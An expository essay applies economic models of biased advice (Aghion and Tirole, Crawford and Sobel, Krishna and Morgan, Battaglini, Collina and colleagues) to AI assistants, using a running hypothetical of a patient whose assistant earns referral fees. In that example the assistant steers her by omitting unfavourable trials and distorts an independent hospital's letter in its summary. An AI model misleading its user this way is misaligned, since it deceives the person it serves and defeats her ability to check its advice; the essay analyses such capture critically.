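# Competing advisers and independent sources of information as a check on a better-informed adviser

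## How a better-informed adviser comes to control a decision

People who have the right to make a decision often know less about it than their advisers. Patients rely on surgeons, ministers on civil servants, company boards on managers, and many people now put such questions to AI systems as well. Bad advice is the obvious danger, but an adviser can also control the decision by determining what the person consents to, even though nothing happens without her consent. An old remedy is to hear from someone else too, such as a rival of the first adviser, an investigator with no stake in the answer, or a second expert who reviews the question afresh.

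The *principal* is the person who has the right to decide and whose interests the decision should serve. An *adviser* is a person or AI system that knows more about the matter than the principal and tells the principal something about it. The adviser's *bias* is the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the decision that is best for the principal, so an adviser can be biased without lying. An *information channel* is a route by which facts or judgements reach the principal, such as a conversation, a laboratory report or direct observation. *Capture* occurs when the principal formally makes the decision but the adviser's aims determine the outcome, because the principal sees only what the adviser supplies.

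A patient with a damaged disc in her spine must decide whether to have an operation, and where. Her AI assistant reads her medical records and summarises the research for her. One clinic pays the assistant's maker a fee for each referral, so the assistant gains if she chooses that clinic. The fee does her no harm if surgery there is her best option. But if she would do better with six months of physiotherapy, the assistant can still lead her to choose the clinic without saying anything false, by describing the trials in which surgery did well and leaving out the ones in which physiotherapy did equally well.

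The assistant can control this patient's decision by choosing the facts she sees, even though she still wants to get better and her values and way of thinking haven't changed. This requires less than the kinds of capture described in writing on government regulators. Much of the older writing is about bribes and similar inducements, which change what the decider wants. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes versions in which an industry woos officials with contributions or the promise of later jobs. Legal scholars also write of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, where, as Engstrom (2013) puts it, an industry somehow convinces its regulators to think like it.

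Honest error is hard to tell apart from capture, since a single wrong recommendation looks the same either way. One test is to imagine the adviser with the same competence but different aims. An assistant that misreads a scan will misread it whichever clinic pays the fee. If the recommendation would change to follow the fee to another clinic, the adviser's aims are influencing it. The test should not depend on intent, and it doesn't, because an adviser may lean towards its own interest without planning to deceive.

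### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their example of a large company, shareholders have formal authority over the board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

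Their model has a principal, a subordinate (here, the adviser) and several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one of the projects would do serious harm. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two agree. By spending effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*; otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same facts with probability *e*. The principal's expected payoff is

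*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort.

The term *EB* covers cases where she has informed herself. She then picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends, and holds both kinds of authority. The term (1 − *E*)*eαB* covers cases where only the subordinate is informed. She then approves his proposal, which gives him the real authority. Approving is her best choice because his project benefits her on average, and if she chose blindly she might pick the harmful one.

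Suppose, for illustration, that the principal learns the facts in 20 cases out of 100, the subordinate learns them in 90, and they prefer the same project 60% of the time. The principal decides for herself in 20 cases. In another 72 she approves the subordinate's proposal, and about 29 of those are projects she would not have chosen had she known what he knew. In the other 8 neither knows the facts and nothing happens. An observer would see her overrule him about seven times. If she stopped investigating, the observer would see no overrulings, but she would approve about 36 projects she would not have chosen had she known the facts.

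The patient can travel the same road in four steps.

1. At first she checks. She looks up a study that the assistant cites, or telephones a clinic. Most checks confirm what the assistant told her, and each one costs her an evening. In Aghion and Tirole's model the principal investigates up to the point where (1 − *αe*)*B* equals the cost of a little more effort. The better informed the adviser and the closer their aims, the less a further check is worth. So she checks less, quite sensibly.
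2. Having checked less, she can no longer tell the recommendation that is best for her from one that is merely tolerable. Approving still beats guessing.
3. Recommendations that favour the paying clinic now go through as easily as any others. The prospect of a refusal no longer keeps them within what a well-informed patient would accept.
4. She can still say no, at any moment and without giving a reason. But to know when to say no she would need facts, and the facts come from the assistant.

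The last step goes somewhat beyond the model, in which the principal can always find things out for herself if she puts in the effort. But Aghion and Tirole do ask whether a subordinate would volunteer information that makes the principal's own investigation easier. Suppose that when she picks her favourite project, he gets on average a fraction *β* of what his best outcome would give him. He gains from her being better informed only if *β* is greater than *e*, the chance that he is well informed himself and could get his own way. A subordinate whose aims are far from hers therefore keeps the information to himself. This is the worrying part for the patient, because the adviser she most needs to check also has the most reason to make checking difficult.

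Overload and haste also give a better-informed adviser more control. A principal who supervises many subordinates has less attention for each. One who must decide quickly investigates only briefly, or not at all if she believes the subordinate's aims are close enough to her own. Aghion and Tirole add, without a formal analysis, that a subordinate with a self-serving proposal might do well to present it late, though the delay could arouse suspicion. For example, a patient who first reads the summary the night before she signs the consent form will find it hard to check the advice or refuse it.

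A principal can gain by giving up some control, because in this model a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. A record without overrulings can also have explanations other than capture. The two may agree, or the subordinate may propose only what he knows the principal will accept, in which case she has more control than the record suggests. She may also know the facts and let small matters pass to build a reputation for restraint, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. Her control depends on whether she would have noticed a bad proposal, and the number of times she refused is poor evidence of that.

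### A ruler and a regulator

Han Fei, a prince of the small Chinese state of Han in the third century BCE, wrote a handbook for rulers that is largely about this problem. In Watson's translation, *Han Feizi*, he lists five ways ministers can "block" a ruler. The first is shutting him out, and the others are controlling the state's wealth, gaining the power to issue orders, doing good deeds in their own names, and building cliques. A ruler whose officials serve the great families keeps his title but becomes their pawn. This happens slowly, and Han Fei compares it to the shifting contours of a landscape, in which a man who was facing west ends up facing east without noticing that he has turned.

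Han Fei advises the ruler to hear proposals from all his wise men before he decides. The ruler should give each office to one man and keep the officials from talking to each other. He should hide his own wishes, since ministers who know them will act in whatever way pleases him. He should also compare what each man proposed with what came of it, then reward or punish him accordingly. Together, these measures let the ruler hear many ministers without letting any of them control who reaches him. But Han Fei does not think that listening is enough. Subordinates will embellish what they tell the ruler, so he should rely in the end on fixed laws and visible results. That works tolerably well for a ruler who sees the same ministers make proposals year after year, but the patient will probably have this operation only once, and she will never see how she would have fared without it.

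If the traditional account is right, Han Fei's death depended on who had access to a ruler. Watson retells the account from a history written about a century later, and is cautious about its reliability. Han Fei went as an envoy to the king of Qin, who admired his writings. A minister, Li Si, persuaded the king to hand Han Fei over for investigation and then sent poison to the prison. Han Fei had no way to reach the king and answer the charge, and drank the poison. The king later regretted his decision.

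The modern precedent comes from American regulation, where Wagner uses "information capture" to mean control over a regulator's decisions through an excess of information. This information includes letters, meetings, technical comments and petitions that the agency must by law consider and that poorer groups cannot afford to review. Information capture does not require corrupt officials, and she argues that it works even on staff determined to resist it, and sometimes even when the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anyone. So an adviser can gain control by telling too much as well as too little. A patient given a forty-page summary full of true and trivial detail may be no better off than one whose assistant left out half the trials.

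Wagner treats the regulator's dependence on industry for facts as a related problem, under the name "information symbiosis". Companies know how their plants run and which pollution controls would work in them, and the regulator often does not. She quotes an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who feared that, without the companies' help, his staff would consult textbooks and write "rules that are ridiculous". In another case a company spent about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and gave it to the agency before the agency had properly begun. A preliminary study of EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, by Wagner and two colleagues, counted the contacts on record before the agency published each proposed rule. The average was 153 with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. (Wagner's main text gives a ratio of more than seven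 hundred to one between industry and the public interest groups. The averages in her footnote come to a little over two hundred to one.)

Contacts do not necessarily mean influence, and the EPA recorded only some of them. Wagner says that highly visible rules often attract a balanced set of interest groups, and her argument covers obscure technical rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume from the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, concludes that past claims of capture were often greatly exaggerated, and points to defences such as judicial review, the press and public comment. That seems a fair warning against seeing capture wherever an expert is influential. It also fits the diagnosis, since each of those defences gives someone other than the industry a way to present facts or objections.

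### What makes a channel independent

A second source of advice can check an adviser only if it has its own evidence, its own interests, and its own route to the person who decides. A source with all three is an *independent channel*. A source can meet any two of these requirements and still fail the third.

Suppose the patient calls an old friend, a retired surgeon with nothing to gain from any clinic. The friend has her own interests and speaks to the patient directly, but she has no records or scan, so the patient reads her the assistant's summary. The friend may notice a contradiction or a strange claim, but she can't notice that the summary omits a trial. If she finds the summary convincing, the patient has heard the same evidence twice. Public interest groups before the EPA are in a similar position when only a plant's owner has detailed figures on it.

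Suppose instead that the patient visits a surgeon at the clinic that pays the referral fee. The surgeon examines her, orders a new scan and talks to her face to face, so both the evidence and the route are new. The surgeon's interest, however, points the same way as the assistant's: each gains if she has the operation there. Agreement between them tells her little. A surgeon at a competing clinic would have a financial interest too, but a different one, and separate interests are what the requirement asks for. (How much a principal can learn from one biased adviser, and how much more from two, is a question with some exact answers in economic theory.)

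Now suppose that a public hospital with no stake in her choice does its own examination and writes to advise her to wait. The assistant summarizes her mail, and she reads in its summary that the hospital "broadly supports treatment". This failure is the easiest to overlook, because the patient did seek an independent opinion and believes she got one. The same failure occurred when Han Fei was imprisoned in Qin, where the evidence existed but someone else controlled whether it reached the king.

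All three requirements can be partly met. For example, two hospitals may rely on the same published trials, and two clinics may have the same owner. An independent source can also be incompetent and give wrong information.

A separate route is hardest to maintain under *tight coupling*, in which one AI continuously supplies or filters most of what a person perceives, remembers and considers. Some people propose that humans should merge with AI, which could make tight coupling permanent. The hospital's letter, the friend's phone call and the patient's own memory of what the surgeon told her might then all reach her through the system they are supposed to check.

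## What one biased adviser reveals, and what two reveal

A principal who knows which way her adviser is biased can try to correct for it. The patient with the damaged disc might assume that her assistant overstates the case for surgery, and discount its recommendations a little. But a maker who wants referrals can anticipate the discount and design the assistant to overstate by more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information still gets through when advice is what economists call *cheap talk*, meaning that the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot verify it.

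### One adviser

In the standard worked case, *θ* is the treatment that would suit the patient best, on a scale from 0 (rest and exercises) to 1 (the most drastic operation). The adviser knows *θ*, but the patient knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. She picks a treatment *y* and loses (*y* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The adviser loses (*y* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias. He wants her treatment to be more drastic than the best one by *b*, and both of them know this.

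The adviser can't credibly report the exact value of *θ*. If the decision-maker believed his reports, an adviser with a bias of 1/20 would say 0.55 when the true value was 0.50. Anticipating this, she would subtract 0.05, which would give him a reason to say 0.60. But vaguer reports can be credible. Suppose he names only an interval that contains *θ*, and she chooses its midpoint. He will name the right interval if, whenever *θ* is on the boundary between two intervals, he is indifferent between their midpoints.

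That condition determines how long the intervals are. If a boundary at *a* has an interval of length *L* below it and one of length *M* above it, the midpoints of the two intervals are *a* − *L*/2 and *a* + *M*/2. The adviser's favourite treatment when *θ* = *a* is *a* + *b*, and this must lie halfway between the midpoints. So *b* = (*M* − *L*)/4, or *M* = *L* + 4*b*, which means that each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

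With a bias of 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three of them fit on the scale, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Four would not fit, because even if the first had no length, the others would add up to 1.2. The patient therefore chooses 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on which interval the adviser names. Her expected squared error is about 0.016, compared with about 0.083 if she had no advice and chose 0.50 every time. So a modestly biased adviser still removes around four-fifths of her expected loss.

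The advice is much more precise at the low end of the scale than at the high end. A report that she needs very little treatment goes against the adviser's leaning, so she can take it almost literally. A report that she needs drastic treatment covers more than half the scale. As the bias grows, fewer intervals fit. Two intervals fit only if 4*b* is less than 1, so she learns nothing when the bias is 1/4 or more.

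The adviser is worse off too. His expected loss is her expected squared error plus *b*², so he would gain if he could bind himself to tell the truth. The provider of an AI system might try to do this by committing to a policy in advance. These figures are the best that the two can achieve. Valsecchi (2018) points out in *Learning from Experts*, a survey of this literature, that there is always another outcome in which the adviser's messages are noise. The principal expects this and ignores them, so he has no reason to say anything useful.

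### A second adviser who has heard the first

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser who also knows *θ* and has a bias of his own. The first adviser speaks in public, the second hears him and then speaks, and the principal decides. Since both advisers know the same thing, the second can help only if his presence changes what the first is willing to say.

Krishna and Morgan prove that this arrangement never produces *full revelation*, in which the principal learns everything the advisers know that bears on the decision. How close she gets depends on whether the advisers want to move the decision in the same direction (*like biases*) or in opposite directions (*opposed biases*).

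In their example of like biases, one adviser has a bias of 1/40 and the other has a bias of 1/9. In the patient's case, the two advisers might be a mildly biased assistant and a surgeon at the clinic that pays the referral fee.

| Whom the principal hears | What she learns | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser with bias 1/40, alone | Which of four intervals holds *θ* | 0.0083 |
| The adviser with bias 1/9, alone | Which of two intervals | 0.0332 |
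| Both, neither aware of the other | Which of five intervals | 0.0081 |
| Both, each aware of the other, with both reports affecting her decision | Which of four intervals, of very uneven length | 0.0247 |

If neither adviser knows about the other, the surgeon's report helps slightly. If they do know, relying on both triples the patient's expected squared error compared with hearing only the milder adviser. When two possible decisions are close together, both advisers prefer the higher one even where the lower one is right, so the first can exaggerate and expect the second to agree. Only decisions that are far enough apart prevent this. In the last row, the top interval runs from about 0.34 to 1, so the patient learns very little about when surgery might be justified.

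She can avoid the damage by ignoring the surgeon. So the precise result is that a second adviser who leans the same way at least as strongly never helps, and he does harm only if she gives his words some weight. (The proof covers outcomes in which a higher *θ* never leads to a less drastic treatment. Krishna and Morgan construct some odd exceptions to that pattern.)

Opposed biases work differently. Suppose a physiotherapist who wants less treatment than is best speaks first, followed by an assistant with a bias of 1/20 towards more. The patient follows the physiotherapist unless the assistant recommends at least 0.1 more treatment than the physiotherapist did, which is twice the assistant's bias, in which case she follows the assistant.

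Suppose the right treatment is 0.50 and the assistant would prefer 0.55. If the physiotherapist reports 0.50, the lowest figure with which the assistant can overrule him is 0.60. That is as far from 0.55 as 0.50 is, so the assistant has nothing to gain by objecting and agrees. If he reports 0.48, the assistant can overrule him with 0.58, which is closer to what it wants. It objects, and the physiotherapist ends up with more treatment than if he had told the truth. If he reports 0.40, the assistant can name 0.55 and get exactly what it wants, so the physiotherapist does best to report 0.50 honestly.

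The threat works until *θ* reaches 0.90. Above that, the assistant would have to name a treatment beyond the top of the scale, so the patient learns only that *θ* lies in the last tenth. Her expected squared error falls to about 0.00008, from 0.016 when she hears the same assistant alone.

The size of the physiotherapist's bias does not affect this calculation. Even if he opposed every operation, he would still be useful as the first speaker. Krishna and Morgan's example pairs an adviser who has a downward bias of 1/2 with one who has an upward bias of 1/3. Alone, neither would reveal anything. When both advise the principal and the one with the bias of 1/3 speaks last, she can learn the exact truth whenever *θ* is below 1/3, and her expected squared error drops from 0.083 to about 0.025. If an adviser with a bias of 1/2 speaks last instead, she learns nothing.

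Krishna and Morgan call an adviser an extremist if he prefers his own end of the scale whatever the truth is, which here means a bias of 1/2 or more. Two extremists on opposite sides convey no information, because nothing the principal could plausibly do would deter the second from objecting. They call this the "crossfire effect" and mention the American television show *Crossfire*, which regularly set a committed right-winger against a committed left-winger.

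*A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, keeps the results on like and opposed biases but reaches a more hopeful conclusion about debate. The 1999 paper lets each adviser speak exactly once and leaves longer exchanges for future research. The 2001 article shows that opposed advisers can bring about full revelation in an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal. The single-round case suggests why another turn might help, since each speaking order can work where the other fails. When the assistant speaks last, there isn't enough room at the top of the scale for its threat to work, and when the physiotherapist speaks last, there isn't enough room at the bottom for his.

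### Advisers who report separately

All of this assumes that the second adviser has heard the first. If they report simultaneously or in private, even two advisers biased in the same direction can reveal everything they know to the principal. Krishna and Morgan describe a simple rule for this case: the principal follows the lower of the two reports. If one adviser tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the principal will follow the lower figure, and reporting too low would hurt him. The rule fails when they speak in turn because the second speaker, having heard an exaggeration, prefers to match it.

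The surgeon at the paying clinic may therefore be quite valuable to the patient before he reads the assistant's summary but useless afterward. Han Fei's advice that a ruler should keep his officials from talking to each other follows the same logic. But private reports help only if the advisers don't coordinate them. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, observes that two advisers with similar biases could meet beforehand and agree to exaggerate. If both say 0.55 when the truth is 0.50, she chooses 0.55, and neither adviser has a reason to break the agreement.

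Advisers sometimes reveal more when they are allowed to confer. Valsecchi describes a model by Wolinsky in which many experts share a bias and each holds a small part of the evidence. The principal learns more if she lets the experts confer within groups and each group sends her a single report.

When two advisers have opposite biases and report separately, the principal has to deter lies in both directions. Battaglini finds that full revelation is possible on a one-dimensional scale if the two biases add up to no more than half the scale's length. The principal needs a scale long enough that she can respond to a disagreement with a decision that punishes whichever adviser caused it.

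Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study two advisers who first choose what to investigate and then report privately to a decision-maker. If both have investigated the same thing and their reports differ, one of them must be lying, but the decision-maker can't tell which. She therefore needs a response that hurts both advisers, whatever the truth is. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response exists when the advisers share the same preferences and have chosen the investigation that suits them best. It may not exist for other investigations, even fully informative ones.

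Their model also qualifies the requirement that an independent channel have its own evidence. If the advisers have unrelated information, comparing their reports can't expose a lie, because honest advisers would differ too. The patient wants separate evidence about the same fact, such as scans of her spine from two hospitals. A scan from one hospital and a blood test from the other would give her more information in total, but each result would be of little use as a check on the other.

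### Decisions with more than one dimension

Most decisions involve more than one quantity, which greatly affects how much biased advisers reveal. Battaglini's draft opens with the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmentalists supplied plenty of information about health and pollution but almost ignored the economy, while their opponents argued mainly about jobs in the car industry. Both sides were strongly biased, but together they gave the House a good deal of information.

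*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that when a decision has more than one dimension and there are two advisers, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. Suppose the patient must decide how big an operation to have and how long to spend in rehabilitation. The assistant wants a bigger operation than she does but agrees with her about rehabilitation, while her insurer's adviser wants shorter rehabilitation but agrees with her about the operation. She can ask the assistant about rehabilitation and the insurer's adviser about the operation, and disregard anything else they say.

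An adviser usually disagrees with the decision-maker a little about everything. In Battaglini's construction, she still finds a question on which he has nothing to gain by lying. Her best decision and the adviser's favourite can be drawn as two points on a map, a distance *d* apart. She lets his answer move her decision only at right angles to the line joining the two points. If a false answer moves her decision by *t* from her best point, it ends up √(*d*² + *t*²) away from his favourite. That is never less than *d*, so he does best by telling the truth, which keeps *t* at zero. This holds however large *d* is. She uses the second adviser's answer to settle the other direction in the same way.

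The method fails if both advisers want to move her away from her own best decision along the same line, even in opposite directions, because she is then back in the one-dimensional problem. On a single scale, if an assistant wants more surgery than she does, the helpful second adviser is someone who wants less. With two quantities to settle, an exact opponent doesn't help with this method, and she does better with someone who disagrees with her about something else.

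Battaglini's draft describes other advantages of the method. The two reports can't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. When losses are quadratic, as here, the advisers can't gain by coordinating their answers. Neither adviser needs to know the other's exact aims. The principal, however, must know the direction of each adviser's bias to work out what to ask. This would be difficult for a patient, who may not know that there is a referral fee.

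### Where full revelation breaks down

In most of these models the advisers know the truth exactly. Battaglini tests the one-dimensional results by giving each adviser a tiny chance of observing a random value instead of the truth, without realising it. He finds that this chance, however small, rules out any outcome in which both advisers report honestly and the principal learns everything. When biases are large, it rules out every outcome in which the principal learns everything.

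A small chance of error badly weakens the one-dimensional results because they depend on what the principal concludes when the reports disagree. If advisers never make mistakes, honest advisers never disagree, so she could interpret a disagreement in any way. In Battaglini's example, any conflict in the direction that suits the advisers makes her conclude that the truth lies at one end of the scale. A patient who heard 0.50 from one adviser and 0.52 from the other would choose either bed rest or the most drastic operation available. Fear of this keeps both advisers honest, but it is hard to believe that anyone would reason that way. Once honest mistakes are possible, she has to weigh how likely each explanation for a disagreement is. A small difference between the reports then shifts her decision only a little, so an adviser can move her slightly his way by shading his report slightly.

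The two-dimensional method passes this test because it never needs the reports to match. It does less well if every observation contains some error. Valsecchi reports a later result by Battaglini, from 2004, that independent errors in the advisers' observations rule out full revelation, however many advisers or dimensions there are. The principal would like to combine everyone's reports so that the errors average out, but to keep the advisers honest she has to restrict what each of them can tell her. Her loss may still be small. Atakan and colleagues cite 2014 work by Ambrus and Lu that finds outcomes arbitrarily close to full revelation with imperfect observation, provided the range of possible truths is wide enough.

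That proviso matters for the two-dimensional method too. Battaglini lets the unknown quantities take any value, so any two answers describe a possible state of the world. Suppose that the patient's two quantities can never add up to more than 1, and that the true values are 0.6 and 0.3. If one adviser reports 0.9 for the first quantity and the other truthfully reports 0.3 for the second, the combination is impossible. The patient knows that at least one report is wrong, and she must choose some other decision. That decision may well be closer to the liar's favourite than the right one was, in which case the liar gains from lying. She again faces the problem of interpreting a disagreement, which the second dimension seemed to remove.

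When advisers have only partial evidence, the best choice of whom to consult, and in what order, can also change. Valsecchi summarises a 1993 model by Austen-Smith in which each of two advisers sees only an imperfect signal. The advisers reveal more when they speak in turn than when they report simultaneously, and it makes little difference whether their biases are alike or opposed. Both findings are in tension with the results for perfectly informed advisers. I would not rely much on a rule such as "always hear rivals separately" without knowing what the advisers can observe.

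Laboratory evidence gives a further reason for caution. In experiments with cheap-talk games involving several advisers, full revelation occurred in particular settings, but the decision makers usually received only part of the information. The advisers exaggerated, broadly as the theory predicts for one special case. The decision makers relied on rules of thumb that varied with the advisers' biases and were not always the best response to what they had heard. Where full revelation did occur, it was seemingly because a rule of thumb happened to match the response the theory requires. These decision makers could at least take the advisers' biases into account, which the patient cannot do if nobody has told her about the fee.

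### Evidence she can check, and lies that cost something

So far the patient has had no way to verify anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie about it. Audited records and published trials roughly fit these models.

In that setting, a sceptical listener can force disclosure even from a single adviser. Suppose every clinic has an audited safety score from 1 to 10, with each score equally common, and can show it or keep quiet. If every clinic kept quiet, the patient would assume an average score of 5.5, so clinics with scores of 6 or more would gain by showing theirs. The patient would then assume that a silent clinic scored between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so clinics with a 4 or a 5 would show their scores too. This repeats until only the worst clinic has nothing to gain by showing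 its score.

This works only if she knows that the score exists and treats silence as bad news. She couldn't question her assistant's silence about the physiotherapy trials because she didn't know about them. A clinic can also safely stay silent if some clinics really have no score, because she might think it is one of them.

If a listener isn't sceptical enough, a rival adviser can reveal what the first one withholds. If two advisers want opposite decisions and both hold the evidence, one will usually want to show what the other wants to hide. When a physiotherapist shows a patient the missing trials, the patient only has to read them, which is much easier than applying the rules for interpreting cheap talk. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) cites the classic reference, a 1986 paper by Milgrom and Roberts, for the point that a decision maker can reach the right choice by relying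 on interested parties who are well informed and effectively deterred from misreporting.

Vaccari models a principal who chooses between two options, which for the patient might be an operation and physiotherapy. The truth is a number that measures how much better the operation is, and is negative if physiotherapy is better. Two advisers with opposed biases know this number, and each reports a figure to the principal without seeing the other's report. An adviser can misreport, but the further his report is from the truth, the more time and effort it takes to produce or the more it puts his reputation at risk.

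Some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium of this model. In some equilibria the principal still always makes the right choice, but Vaccari argues that these are implausible for much the same reason as before, since they depend on sudden jumps in what she believes. In the more plausible equilibria, each adviser sometimes tells the truth and sometimes misreports. When both tell the truth, their figures match and she can be certain of the answer. When their reports favour different options, she knows that at least one is misreporting and that the truth lies somewhere in between. If the two advisers are evenly matched, she does best to follow the more extreme report.

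When one option is far better for the patient than the other, both advisers tell the truth even though their interests conflict, because a lie large enough to change her choice would hurt the adviser more than it could help. They misreport mostly in closer cases, where the wrong choice harms her less. Under these conditions, rivalry therefore protects her best against the worst mistakes.

Vaccari also applies the model to courts. Shin had found that when evidence is fully verifiable, a contest between opposing parties always serves a judge better than an inquiry led by the court. Vaccari shows that the inquiry may be better when the parties can misreport. How much protection rivalry gives therefore depends on how much effort and risk a false report involves. An AI assistant can write a plausible but misleading summary with hardly any effort, so the main deterrent is the risk of being found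 out. If that risk is also small, the patient is nearly back to cheap talk.

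## When competition between AI assistants serves the user

The provider of an AI system can fix how the system will answer before anyone asks it a question, which a human adviser can rarely do. Training a model takes a lot of time and money, so the provider has to keep whatever it releases for a while. Economists study this kind of commitment as *Bayesian persuasion*, a model Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In this model, an informed sender commits to a rule for what to tell a receiver in each situation, and the receiver knows the rule when she decides.

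Commitment alone may do nothing for the user. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model an assistant with no rivals. The user answers several yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible, while the assistant wants her to answer yes as often as possible. Suppose the patient with the damaged disc asks whether each of several treatments would help her. Each would help with probability 0.3, and the answers are independent. Out of 100 cases, the assistant does best by saying yes in all 30 where the treatment helps and in 30 of the 70 where it doesn't. A yes is then right half the time, which is just enough for her to follow it. She makes the right choice in 70 cases, the same number as if she had refused every treatment. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user gains nothing whenever the answers are independent. If the answers are related,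 she can gain something, but her score never exceeds one and a half times what she would score unaided.

### Aims that average out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether rivalry can rescue the user when no provider shares her aims. If she takes action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, she gets a benefit *u*(*a*, *y*) between 0 and 1. Provider *i* gets *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) from the same action, whichever assistant she consulted. Their condition is that there are weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

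| Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ *ε* for every action *a* and every state *y*.

In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims comes within *ε* of the user's own. These weights must exist, but nobody has to know them. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to the value of every outcome doesn't change which outcome is best.

Their main example is a doctor who uses AI systems that are each sponsored by a drug company. Suppose a patient is in pain and can take drug 1, drug 2 or neither. Each AI provider values her health as she does, but also gains 0.2 when she takes its sponsor's drug and loses 0.2 when she takes the rival's.

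| Her choice | Provider 1 gets | Provider 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | *u* + 0.2 | *u* − 0.2 | *u* |
| Drug 2 | *u* − 0.2 | *u* + 0.2 | *u* |
| Neither | *u* | *u* | *u* |

Both providers are strongly biased, since each would sacrifice up to 0.4 of her benefit to move her from the rival's drug to its own. But their biases cancel out, so the average of the providers' aims is exactly her own aim and the condition holds with *ε* = 0.

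Suppose that both providers earn 0.2 from any prescription, perhaps because one parent company owns both drugs. Each provider's payoff is *u* + 0.2 if she takes either drug and *u* if she takes neither, so every weighted average of their payoffs is the same. Adding the best constant, −0.1, still leaves the average 0.1 too high if she takes a drug and 0.1 too low if she doesn't. The condition therefore fails for any *ε* below 0.1, and adding more assistants with the same interest wouldn't help.

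This failure can hurt the patient. Of 100 patients like her, suppose 60 do much better on a drug, 20 do slightly better without one (by 0.1), and 20 do much better without one. Both assistants recommend a drug to the first two groups. The recommendation is right three times out of four and she can't tell which group she is in, so she follows it. Neither provider would gain from a more honest policy, because each earns 0.2 from a prescription that leaves a patient in the second group 0.1 worse off.

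Adding a third assistant with the opposite interest makes the condition hold again, much as opposed biases help in cheap talk. Suppose an insurer offers this assistant and loses 0.2 on any prescription. The biases cancel again if the insurer's aims get a weight of one half and the aims of the other two get a quarter each.

### The guarantee

Collina and colleagues get their most general result from a game in which the user picks one assistant:

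1. Each provider commits to a policy, meaning a rule for how its assistant replies at every point in any conversation.
2. The user compares the policies and picks the assistant that would benefit her most on average.
3. She consults only that assistant and acts on what she learns.
4. Every provider gains or loses by what she does, including the providers she didn't pick.

They prove that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own policy, the user's expected benefit is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would deliver. That hypothetical assistant has the same information and the same limits on how long it can talk as the real ones.

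The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user is doing worse than that in equilibrium. If any provider switched to the aligned policy, she would pick its assistant over her current one, and what she did next would be the same whichever provider had switched. With *ε* = 0, the weighted average of the providers' gains from switching equals her own gain, which is positive. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, so the original position wasn't an equilibrium. With a larger *ε*, the weighted average can misstate her benefit by up to *ε* before the switch and up to *ε* after it, so the argument works only if she is missing out on more than 2*ε*.

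When both providers profit from any prescription, *ε* is 0.1 and the guarantee allows an average loss of up to 0.2, but the loss can be much smaller. In the example above, 20 patients in 100 lose 0.1 each, so the average loss is 0.02.

Collina and colleagues also analyze a user who consults all the assistants before each decision. She gets the same 2*ε* guarantee if an aligned assistant could teach her outright which action is best. Another version allows for a fallible user, who chooses better options more often but not always. Its error term shrinks extremely slowly as the conversation gets longer. By their formula, with three options and a one-in-ten chance of failure, she would need about 90 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the error in her estimates down to 0.1. That is a worst-case figure, but I still wouldn't rely on this version in practice.

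Hearing several assistants isn't enough if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and who starts out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor's and defence attorney's aims add up exactly to hers, but each picks his policy as if she heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, so a defendant reported innocent is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. After hearing both, she averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either. Full information would give her 2.

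### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that providers commit to their policies, don't form coalitions, and play an equilibrium, and that the user can rank the policies by expected benefit.

The patient's assistant is committed only until its maker changes something. The maker could update the assistant or sign a referral deal a week after she subscribes. Collina and colleagues say that as AI agents retain more memory between sessions and adapt over time, game-theoretic models without commitment, such as cheap talk, may become more relevant. If the patient could re-evaluate the assistants after every change and move to a better one, she would be roughly back in the original game, but she would have to notice the change and still be free to switch.

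Ranking the assistants is probably the hardest part for her. She would need to know how much each one would help her on average, including on questions where it leaves out half the trials, and she can't learn that from a single operation. A hospital that follows thousands of patients could rank them much better, and Collina and colleagues suggest that an employer might choose a provider after a period of evaluation. The proof relies on ranking because when a provider switches to the aligned policy, the user has to recognise that it is better. If she can't, the honest provider doesn't win her as a user and loses its reason to be honest.

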